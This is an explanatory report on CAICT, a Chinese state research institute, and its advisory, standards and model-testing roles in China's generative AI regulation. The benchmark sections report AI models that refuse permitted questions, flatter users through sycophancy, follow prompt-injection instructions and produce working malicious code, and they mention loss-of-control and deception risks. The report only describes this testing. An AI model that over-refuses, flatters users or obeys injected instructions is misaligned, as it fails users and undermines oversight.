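# CAICT's role in China's generative AI regulation and its policy advice to the industry ministry

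## What CAICT is and who makes China's AI rules

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state research institute in Beijing. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees China's telecoms networks and much of its industry. CAICT's staff study new technologies, including artificial intelligence, 5G, cloud computing and cybersecurity. They also help write technical standards, test and certify products, and advise officials on policy.

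CAICT cannot make or enforce binding rules. Government departments do that, and the leading department for chatbots, image generators and similar services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, rather than MIIT. In July 2023 the CAC and six other bodies jointly issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures). CAICT did not sign them, and the text does not mention it. An institute without legal authority can still have considerable influence, because officials depend on others for technical advice, early drafts and product testing. These roles are easy to confuse with one another and with legal authority.

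### A research institute under the industry ministry

CAICT dates from 1957, when it was the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. Its name changed as the ministries above it changed. It became the telecommunications research institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998, and of MIIT in 2008, according to a member profile from the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group. In English it was also called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research (CATR). Some people in the industry still used that name in 2018, according to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a reference work from a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

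CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a catalogue of its services, describes the academy as a research "public institution" (*shiye danwei*) directly under MIIT. Under Chinese law, public institutions are bodies that the state sets up to provide services such as research, teaching or health care. They are neither companies nor government departments. They have no general power to regulate, though a law or regulation can delegate a particular task to them.

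The state pays for at least some of what CAICT builds. In *中国信息通信研究院信息通信技术产业创新基地建设项目 施工招标资格预审公告*, a tender notice for a new base in Beijing's Tongzhou district, the academy estimates the construction contract at 2.45 billion yuan and lists central government investment as the only source of funding. The plans cover about 286,000 square metres of floor space. This construction funding doesn't show who pays for the academy's daily work. The 2021 catalogue lists commissioned tests, certification and consultancy for companies and every level of government, so CAICT has customers outside the ministry. It therefore advises the officials who oversee an industry while providing services to firms in that industry.

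The catalogue's AI pages list trials of key AI technologies, assessments of "trustworthy AI" and graded evaluations of AI systems alongside help with AI standards, policy research and industrial planning. A separate section on digital security describes tools for checking deepfake, speech-recognition and face-recognition products.

CAICT had already worked this way in mobile telecoms. In 2013 MIIT and two other departments guided the creation of a national group, led by CAICT, to develop 5G. The academy then ran trials, worked on standards and tested equipment. DigiChina described it as a key technical certifier in the 5G trials, which MIIT oversaw.

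### How its advice reaches the government

By its own count, CAICT led support for drafting 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents between 2013 and mid-2021. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued nine of the national documents, and the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the other eight. Of the ministry documents, 49 came from several ministries jointly and 63 from single ministries.

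Those totals come from a promotional catalogue, and "led the support for drafting" could mean anything from writing most of a text to supplying background research. The AI examples that CAICT names are the State Council's AI development plan and MIIT's three-year action plan for AI. Both set goals and set out what officials should promote, but neither sets binding rules for companies. The count also stops two years before the Interim Measures. It is good evidence that ministries regularly turn to CAICT for help with policy documents, but it is not evidence of who wrote the 2023 rules.

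Outside descriptions agree that CAICT has an advisory role. DigiChina reported that senior CAICT staff spoke at conferences and wrote articles giving MIIT's view of an industry or technology, and that CAICT experts contributed to legislation, including the Cybersecurity Law. DigiChina also interpreted CAICT's white papers, which are long public reports on subjects such as big data and AI safety, as part of MIIT's effort to claim a role in technology policy while other party and state bodies competed for the same role. That observation is from 2018, but it still helps in reading CAICT's publications on AI, which may be both sound technical work and a bid by the ministry for influence.

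The Chinese government has similarly called CAICT a think tank and research institute directly under MIIT, and said it plays an active role in developing policies, laws and standards. The description comes from a submission listed on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency (ITU, 2025).

The subtitle of New America's *Profile* (2018), the DigiChina text on the American think tank's website, makes a stronger claim, crediting CAICT with "significant regulatory roles". The roles the profile describes are technical. For instance, CAICT certified equipment in the 5G trials and was one of the outside organisations approved to take part in cybersecurity reviews of network products. If "regulatory" means making rules or punishing those who break them, nothing in the profile supports the claim. Technical work can still influence regulation, since a regulator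 may act on what the testers find, but the regulator makes the legal decision.

CAICT also works for bodies other than MIIT. A diagram in its catalogue shows five government partners: MIIT, the party office that doubles as the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and local governments. MIIT's researchers are therefore less separate from the CAC's rules than an organisation chart would suggest.

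### The other bodies involved

MIIT dates from 2008. *Original Source*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists the ministry's main duties as industrial planning, policies and standards, support for major technical equipment and communications innovation, and information security. MIIT is interested in AI partly as a regulator and partly as a ministry that wants Chinese industry to grow.

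The CAC regulates online content and data, and leads on binding rules for public AI services. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, which gives it more political standing than an ordinary agency. Its technical body is the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, which has coordinated responses to cyber incidents since 2002.

The National Development and Reform Commission is the government's economic planning agency. It shapes industrial strategy and large investments, and it co-signed the Interim Measures.

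TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the technical standards that give detail to the CAC's AI rules. DigiChina found CAICT experts on key TC260 working groups in 2018, which let the academy take part in a process close to the CAC without putting it in charge.

CAICT has more control in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies and research institutes. CAICT writes that it set up the alliance to promote the industry, and in practice CAICT leads it. It regularly works through such alliances. Its alliance for the industrial internet (networks that connect factories and machines) had 1,890 members by 2021. An alliance can help competing firms agree on a test or a set of commitments, but it has no legal power over firms that stay out.

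The academy also houses an MIIT Key Laboratory for AI evaluation. The ministry's name gives the laboratory's tests some official standing, but passing them does not amount to a licence.

### Laws, ministry rules and standards

Chinese law separates the documents these bodies issue into several kinds, and how much a contribution from CAICT can matter depends on the kind of document. News reports sometimes call all of them "regulation".

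| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | Example or use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law |
| Ministry rule | One or more government departments | Binding, but subordinate to laws | The Interim Measures |
| National standard | The national standards authorities, often from a committee's draft | Mandatory or recommended, depending on the standard | Technical requirements from TC260 |
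| Industry standard | The department in charge of the industry, such as MIIT for telecoms | Recommended | Specifications and test methods for products |

The State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws and above ministry rules. Associations and alliances such as the AIIA can publish group standards, which have less official standing than industry standards, for their members and anyone else who chooses to adopt them.

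A recommended standard is formally voluntary, but it becomes hard to avoid if a regulator uses it to judge compliance or large customers write it into their contracts. A body without legal authority can therefore have a lasting effect through standards. An expert who helps define a test may shape what companies do more than someone who comments on a broad clause in a rule. This influence depends on a regulator or buyer adopting the test, since no company would have to use a method for measuring harmful answers just because CAICT published it.

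The ranking of laws above ministry rules also affects penalties. The Interim Measures are based on four laws covering cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under those and other laws and regulations. If none of them covers the violation, the departments can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to fix the problem. They can order it to suspend the service if it refuses or if the case is serious.

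### The Interim Measures of 2023

The CAC published a draft of the Measures for public comment on 11 April 2023. According to the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), a CAC office meeting adopted the Measures on 23 May, and the heads of seven bodies signed them on 10 July. The CAC put them online on 13 July, according to an English rendering of its web page, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). They took effect on 15 August.

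Seven bodies signed the Measures: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration. According to the notice at the head of the text, the CAC adopted the Measures at a meeting and the other six agreed to them. MIIT was not the lead author, but its consent gave the ministry a formal say and CAICT a channel for its advice.

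The Measures cover services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company counts as a provider even if it offers the service through a programming interface, which lets other firms build a model into their own products. The Measures also cover services from abroad. If one of these breaches Chinese requirements, the CAC is to notify the relevant organisations to take technical measures against it. Any separate state rules for news, publishing, film and the arts take priority.

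Article 2 also exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and similar bodies from the Measures when they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train and study a model under this exemption, and a firm can run one for its own staff. Other laws, such as those on personal information, still apply to them. The exemption depends on who receives the service, regardless of how capable the model is.

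Covered providers must keep many kinds of prohibited content out of their systems' output, including incitement to subvert the state and false and harmful information. They must use lawfully sourced training data and take steps against discrimination. When they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms.

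Article 16 divides enforcement among eight kinds of department, each responsible for its own field. They include the CAC and the industry and information technology departments. During an inspection, officials can require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how large the dataset is, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works.

Article 19 leaves room for bodies like CAICT. It requires the "relevant institutions and personnel" who take part in security assessments and inspections to keep state secrets, business secrets and personal information confidential. The drafters evidently expected organisations other than the regulators to help with the technical work, but the article names none and gives them no powers and no duty except confidentiality.

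### People who have moved between the institutions

Careers also connect these organisations. Cao Shumin, one of the seven signatories of the Interim Measures, signed as head of the broadcasting regulator. She had come from the CAC, the lead regulator, where she had been a deputy director since January 2022, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy. Caixin's *Cyberspace Watchdog Official Picked to Lead China’s Media Regulator* (2023), which reported her move in May 2023, described her as a veteran telecoms researcher.

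Yu Xiaohui rose through CAICT and then moved to the ministry above it. An old ITU biography, *YU Xiaohui*, lists him as chief engineer of CATR. He later became CAICT's president and deputy party secretary, according to the official résumé in CNR's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026). Xinhua's *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026) reported that the State Council made him a vice minister of MIIT in September 2026. The promotion gave CAICT no new powers, but the ministry's leadership now includes someone who knows the academy's work firsthand. He was promoted three years after the Interim Measures, so the promotion cannot explain anything in them.

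Yu spoke for MIIT at a telecoms exhibition three days after the announcement. He urged the industry to study early how AI would transform communications networks, and to expand and connect its computing facilities (Zhou, 2026, *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*).

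## How CAICT's research and drafting feed into AI rules

CAICT can help with an AI rule in four ways. It can supply analysis, such as a white paper or test results, which officials may use or ignore. Officials can ask its experts questions or send them a draft for comment. Officials can also ask CAICT to write part of the text. After the rule is issued, CAICT staff can explain it to companies and the public.

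Evidence that CAICT helped with a rule in one way doesn't prove that it helped in another. A white paper that resembles a later rule may have influenced it, or both may have drawn on the same public debate. A regulator that publishes an expert's commentary on a rule evidently trusts the expert, but the expert may not have helped write the rule. Officials can also change any passage that an expert drafts.

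### How the CAC drafts a rule

Most of the drafting happens behind closed doors. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, reconstructed the usual steps, partly from conversations with people who had advised on the drafting. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The paper concentrates on two rules that came before the Interim Measures. One, from 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news and video feeds. The other, from 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters. The CAC appears to have followed the same steps for both:

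1. One of the CAC's bureaus, of which there are more than a dozen, takes the lead.
2. The bureau consults outside experts from universities, think tanks and companies. A single rule may involve more than a hundred of them. Some offer general ideas, while others draft passages, and the CAC sometimes sets up a formal drafting group.
3. The bureau sends its draft to the CAC's other bureaus, and then to other ministries and agencies.
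4. The CAC publishes a draft for public comment.
5. It revises the text and sends it round the ministries again. Those with a stake in the subject may co-sign the final version.

The CAC needs the outsiders because it knows far more about controlling online content than about how AI works. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report that CAC officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details" of algorithms in a meeting with ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and that the company's staff resorted to metaphors to explain them.

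CAICT could enter this process at two points. The lead bureau can consult it at the start, or MIIT can ask it for help when the ministry receives a draft. In the second case, CAICT's input would reach the CAC as the ministry's own comments, and outsiders could not trace it back.

Comments from other agencies can change a rule considerably. The final rule on recommendation algorithms bans using them for unfair competition, but the draft did not. Sheehan thinks the antitrust regulator, which co-signed the final rule, most likely asked for the ban. MIIT co-signed that rule, the deep synthesis rule and the Interim Measures, so it also had the opportunity to ask for changes.

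The experts the CAC consults on a rule depend partly on which bureau leads the drafting, since bureau heads often turn to people they already know. Published rules do not name the lead bureau, but Sheehan infers it from the office that collected the public comments. This suggests that the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the 2021 and 2022 rules, and that the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the 2023 rule on generative AI. Contacts CAICT made during the earlier rules would therefore not necessarily have helped it with the 2023 rule.

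*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) singles out CAICT and an institute at Tsinghua University among the think tanks and scholars "feeding into" the rulemaking. This is good evidence that CAICT matters in these debates, but the phrase could refer to research, consultation or drafting, and it does not show which of these CAICT did for any particular rule.

### The 2019 committee on online content

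The CAC's request for help in 2019 is the best-documented case of CAICT working on a subject that the CAC later regulated. Two developments had worried the party and its regulators. ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, had become China's most popular by letting an algorithm choose each reader's stories, which weakened the party's control over the news people saw. Then, in February 2019, a video spread across the Chinese internet in which a user had swapped one actress's face for another's.

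Early that year the CAC asked the AIIA, CAICT's industry alliance, to create a "Cyberspace Technical Committee". CAICT led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. Sheehan's account of its first year relies on a slide deck that appeared on the alliance's website in 2020. The committee worked on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, and the use of AI to detect illegal content, and it held workshops with academics, think tanks and large platform companies.

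On recommendation algorithms, the committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect users' right to choose, and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 the AIIA had turned the requirements into a certification for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems. A certificate helped a company sell to government buyers, and preparing for it gave the company some idea of what regulators might ask for later, but it did not fully protect the company from the law.

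The deepfake work mostly involved gathering information. In January 2020 the committee asked companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes, and to send recommendations. It also began drafting methods for testing the detectors. It built a prototype system for managing fabricated videos, but little is known about how it worked.

The CAC had commissioned the work, and CAICT's committee wrote a voluntary pledge and a set of test requirements. Sheehan calls these and the certification a rough sketch of where the rules for recommendation algorithms were heading. He thinks the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technologies and try out possible responses.

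It is much harder to show that the binding rules drew on the committee's documents. The pledge's "right to choose" resembles the 2021 rule, which lets users turn off recommendations and delete the tags a platform uses to personalise them. But the CAC had already referred to users' right to make selections in a broader rule on online content in December 2019, without explaining what the right meant. The committee was then in its first year, so either body could have taken the idea from the other.

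Sheehan also looked for the origins of the most distinctive parts of the two rules and traced none of them to CAICT. Advisers on the drafting told him that protections for delivery workers were included because of a September 2020 magazine exposé about couriers who risked their lives to meet deadlines set by algorithms. The term "deep synthesis" came from the research institute of Tencent, a technology company that wanted a less alarming word than "deepfake". The algorithm registry, in which companies must file details of their systems, may owe something to a legal scholar who had called for one in 2016, or to a New York City directory that an expert mentioned during the CAC's consultations. The committee may still have shaped the more technical provisions, or officials' general understanding of the subject.

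The working relationship outlasted the 2019 committee. In September 2023 the AIIA set up a Safety and Security Governance Committee, whose tasks include supporting policy development. Its head is Shi Lin, a CAICT director who also led the 2019 committee.

### The Interim Measures

CAICT was studying generative AI before ChatGPT made it a pressing subject for regulators. Its 2022 white paper on AI-generated content, according to a short description from CSIS, discussed the technology's possible impacts, focusing on consumer uses in online shopping, film and television, and news. Officials could consult this survey from a state institute, but it is unknown whether the people drafting the Interim Measures used it.

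The CAC could also work from its own deep synthesis rule, which it had finalised on 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. Sheehan found that the CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI covered almost the same ground, with more emphasis on text and training data. The CAC's earlier work can therefore explain much of the draft without a new contribution from CAICT.

The text changed a good deal between April and July:

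| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt unless the organisation offers the service to the public in mainland China |
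| Security assessment | Before any service opens to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Model that produces prohibited content | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Provider must correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws do not cover | None beyond those in other laws |

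The change to the accuracy requirement probably mattered most to developers. A chatbot produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so no developer can guarantee that every answer will be true. Sheehan called the April requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots. Under the July text, a company has to work to improve accuracy, and one wrong answer does not by itself break the rule.

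Nearly all of these changes made the rule easier on industry, as MIIT might have wanted. CAICT's white paper had covered the commercial uses that a strict rule might have held back. But the economic planning agency and the science ministry, which also signed the final text, have reasons to encourage new technology too, and companies and scholars had a chance to comment. MIIT may have argued for a lighter rule with CAICT's help, but several other explanations fit the changes equally well.

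There is no documentation that CAICT wrote any article in the Measures. A contribution is plausible because CAICT has helped ministries with policy documents and the CAC's process allows for one, but that is not enough to credit it with particular wording.

After the Interim Measures took effect, CAICT turned to how companies could govern their models in practice. In November 2023 it published a report on the governance of large models, subtitled "from Rules to Practice". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the US and British AI safety institutes, lists some of the risks the report discussed, including models that repeat sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and humans losing control of AI systems. Loss of control goes well beyond the online content the CAC had focused on since 2019. The report came too late to affect the Interim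 Measures, but it could inform later standards or legislation.

In March 2024 CAICT and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, invited companies to submit good examples of how they managed the risks of advanced models. The examples could cover tests of a model's abilities, attempts to make it misbehave, and security controls. CAICT had gathered information in a similar way in 2020, when its committee asked companies about deepfake software. Regulators can learn from CAICT what companies already do, without asking each one.

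### The 2026 rules on ethics review

MIIT itself took the lead on an AI rule, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. It consulted on a draft from 7 August to 22 September 2025, according to the *China* entries of Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. MIIT and nine other departments issued the final version in April 2026, as Xinhua reported in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

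These ethics measures require companies, universities, hospitals and research institutes that work on AI to set up ethics committees. They cover research and development that may pose risks to people's dignity or health, public order, the environment or sustainable development. They can therefore apply to a laboratory that offers no service to the public, even though the Interim Measures would exempt it.

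*China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article, includes a full English translation of the rules, which set out the review procedure. The project leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources and planned tests, and includes an assessment of the ethical risks and a plan for handling them. At least five committee members meet to consider the project's benefits, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy protection. Within 30 days, or longer in complex cases, the committee approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it. It must check approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them if the risks have changed. Two members can handle a low-risk project.

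Three kinds of project also need a second review by a panel of outside experts, which a government department or provincial authority organises:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that could influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

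The category of systems that could influence public opinion overlaps with the services that the CAC already registers and assesses. Under Article 26 of the ethics measures, a project may not need the second review if it already faces registration or approval under the rules on generative AI, deep synthesis or recommendation algorithms, and that process covers ethical requirements. The translated measures don't require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, although Geopolitechs describes the new system as a dual track with that requirement. Article 26 seems meant to spare companies from being reviewed twice. For many public chatbots, the CAC's process could replace the expert panel that MIIT's rule would otherwise require.

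The translated text of the measures doesn't mention CAICT, and the academy's part in drafting them is undocumented, as is its part in the Interim Measures. MIIT could easily have asked CAICT for help, but it also had other researchers to call on. In April 2025, four months before the draft came out, another state institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development, published a long study of AI ethics, *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025). The unit responsible also serves as a legal service centre for MIIT. The study sorted the risks into violations of individual rights, discrimination, harm to society, unclear responsibility and loss of control, and it recommended improving the legal framework. Even if the measures drew heavily on research from the ministry's institutes, CAICT need not have been the main source.

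### CAICT's planned ethics review centre

CAICT may have a larger role in carrying out the ethics measures than in writing them. Organisations that have no ethics committee, or whose committee lacks the expertise to judge a particular project, must take the project to an ethics review and service centre. Local authorities and government departments can rely on existing institutions to set up these centres, which they also supervise.

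MIIT first tested the arrangement in selected cities. The pilot was due to run from 1 June to 30 November 2026, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Provincial authorities nominated one or two cities each. The plan called for setting up committees and review centres, collecting examples of ethical risks, holding at least three expert reviews, and turning successful methods into standards. In late August, MIIT was organising reviews in several cities, the Beijing News reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026).

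That month CAICT was preparing its own AI ethics-review centre. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) that the centre would review AI projects and advise companies. Bi Chunli, deputy head of CAICT's Technology Ethics Research Center, said in a presentation that CAICT planned to speed up the work in the second half of 2026.

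Such a centre would have more power than CAICT gets from its research. Under the ethics measures, it would decide on projects that organisations bring to it, as an internal committee would, and could reject them or demand changes. The measures also let government departments hire a centre to carry out the second, expert review. But an organisation with a capable committee doesn't have to use a centre, and a centre can't punish anyone. The authorities handle violations under existing laws.

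The arrangement also creates a possible conflict of interest. Centres may sell advice and training as well as reviews. Article 11 bars a centre from carrying out both the first and the second review of the same project, but not from advising a company on a project and then reviewing it. Some projects that reach CAICT's centre could also come from companies that already pay for its tests.

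## CAICT's model tests compared with those under the Cyberspace Administration

CAICT's tests of AI models and the security assessment under the Interim Measures both put long lists of risky questions to a model and count the bad answers. They differ mainly in the consequences of a poor result. CAICT's tests are voluntary, and a company can use a good result in its marketing and ignore a bad one. The security assessment is compulsory before launch for chatbots and other services offered to the public that could influence public opinion.

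### Fangsheng and the AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Its current platform, Fangsheng, includes an AI Safety Benchmark that checks a model's answers for problems such as gender bias, violent content and breaches of "public order and morality". The benchmark has also looked for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may mean CAICT is concerned about humans losing control of AI.

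CAICT published the first results on 10 April 2024, after putting 7,343 questions in 12 categories to eight models. Each model received a responsibility score, which is the share of prompts it answered properly, and a safety score, which is the share it either answered properly or refused. CAICT did not reveal which model earned which score.

Suppose a model receives 100 prompts, answers 70 properly, refuses 20 and gives 10 bad answers. Its responsibility score is 70% and its safety score is 90%. A model that refused every prompt would score 0% for responsibility and 100% for safety, so a high safety score means little without the responsibility score.

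In mid-2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, checked three Chinese safety benchmarks, including CAICT's, for his newsletter, ChinAI. He reported in *Abandoned?* that CAICT was publishing new results every quarter, while the other two benchmarks had not been updated for about a year and a half. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle other media, such as images. The tests used attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone slips in instructions that override the developer's. The next round covered only hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. All fifteen models in CAICT's hallucination tests had rates above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

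Ding first thought the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew that conclusion in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. He had missed a July 2025 test of 15 models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

The full results came out that November, and AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, summarised them. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models resisted 53.7% of prompts to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose and rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. AI has improved quickly since then, so these figures may not hold for the same companies' current models.

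CAICT invited companies to register for its first assessments of 2026, with tests in June and July and certificates to follow. The programme now also covers AI smartphones, automated testing by AI agents, and how much coding an AI system can do on its own.

The latest results, from 5 November 2026, concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or principle. The 26 models gave in to the user 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst did so 25.5% of the time, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), a technology news item. Fourteen models were above 10%, eleven were below 5%, and one was between 5% and 10%.

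Most of CAICT's published results are anonymised, so customers can't use them to choose a safer model. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part in the tests largely for commercial reasons, because they can show their scores to potential buyers. Buyers are therefore more likely to hear about good scores than bad ones.

Developers seldom publish safety test results themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The companies may have run other tests privately.

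### Whether MIIT uses the results

Some people at MIIT know about the results. The CAICT report with the hallucination figures had four authors, whose affiliations included MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. But there is no documented case of MIIT restricting a model or requiring a company to fix one because of a CAICT score.

The November 2026 sycophancy test also drew on the 2026 edition of an "AI safety evaluation framework for the industry and information technology field". TMTPost doesn't name the framework's issuer, but MIIT is responsible for that field. The ministry may be moving towards a common set of tests for the companies it oversees, with CAICT carrying out some of them.

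CAICT also has competition from another MIIT institute. In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate safety benchmark. It argued that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standardised platform to help with compliance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The new benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the standard behind the CAC's assessment. MIIT evidently hasn't made CAICT's benchmark its only official test.

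### The security assessment under Article 17

The compulsory assessment comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures. The provider tests its own service and submits a report on the results when it files details of its algorithms. By mid-2025 the registry listed 3,739 generative AI tools, according to an analysis by Kendra Schaefer of Trivium that ChinAI cited. CAICT's published rounds have covered far fewer.

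The article doesn't specify what the assessment should contain or what counts as a pass. TC260 first supplied those details in a technical document finalised on 29 February 2024, AI Safety in China reported. It chose a technical document over a formal standard because companies urgently needed to know how to comply, according to SESEC. A formal standard would have required an open call for organisations to help draft it. TC260 still held closed-door sessions where Chinese and foreign companies could ask questions, and it took comments by email.

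TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard. SESEC reported that it published a draft on 23 May 2024 and planned trials in which companies would assess themselves. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard. But its introduction gives filing and registration as one of its uses, so a provider that ignores it would struggle to get through that process.

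The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, but also violent or pornographic content;
- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health;
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation;
- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

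To test for these risks, a provider needs three banks of questions:

| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automated checking | At least 90% of answers free of the risks in each check |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
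| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third question bank stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. It must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects. In a sample of 300 questions, the model may refuse no more than 15. CAICT's responsibility score also falls when a model refuses too much, but the benchmark's two scores don't separate sensible refusals from unnecessary ones.

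The 90% mark in the first test is closer to CAICT's safety score. A refusal normally contains none of the 31 risks, so the model with 70 proper answers, 20 refusals and 10 bad answers would score exactly 90% and pass, if each bad answer contained one of those risks. A passing model could therefore give 100 bad answers to 1,000 test questions. The standard also requires providers to monitor what users type and to suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal content.

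Before training a model, a developer must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". CAICT's tests of a finished model's answers can't show whether its developer did this.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

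The standard is also narrower than CAICT's testing in some respects. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an early version of the technical document mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI systems and help making biological weapons. The first draft of the national standard left them out. The final list of 31 risks doesn't mention cyberattacks or loss of human control, both of which CAICT has studied. A coding model could do well on the standard's questions and still help a novice write malicious software.

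### Who wrote the standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's text lists 41 drafting organisations, and CAICT is not among them. The China Electronics Standardization Institute is listed first and CNCERT second. The companies include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

MIIT's institutes still had a large part in the work. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, both on the list, belong to MIIT. The ministry therefore contributed technical expertise to the CAC's main AI test through institutes other than CAICT.

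CAICT staff may have helped with the standard even though it doesn't name CAICT. CAICT experts have sat on TC260 working groups and could have commented on drafts. The standard also lists a Shi Lin among its individual drafters. The CAICT director who led the 2019 committee on online content has the same name, but the list gives no affiliations, so the drafter could be someone else.

CNCERT has a more visible role. It helped draft the standard and, in 2025, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 with TC260. The framework classifies AI risks and proposes responses, and many other Chinese experts contributed to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CNCERT and TC260 as bodies under the CAC, although TC260 formally belongs to the national standards administration.

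TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), prepared under the CAC's guidance, warns about automated cyberattacks and about AI that speeds up its own improvement. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), the framework gives considerable attention to extreme risks such as loss of control, and TC260 is using the framework's list of risks to plan new standards. CAICT tested for some of these dangers earlier, but new TC260 standards could add them to the tests that companies have to pass.

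### Which institution has more influence

The CAC and its technical bodies have more influence than CAICT over binding AI rules because they control the required assessment and have more direct access to China's top leaders. CAICT arguably has more influence through voluntary cooperation with industry.

Some descriptions of CAICT seem to give it a larger role. In 2018, the DigiChina profile on New America's website credited it with "an outsized influence" on China's information and communications technology sector. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judged in 2024 that CAICT was probably highly influential in the AI industry because it leads the AIIA. But the DigiChina profile predates all of the CAC's main AI rules and covers a much broader sector. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* was looking for equivalents of foreign AI safety institutes, so it gave weight to CAICT's testing. Both can be right about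 CAICT's standing in industry even if CAICT has little control over regulation.

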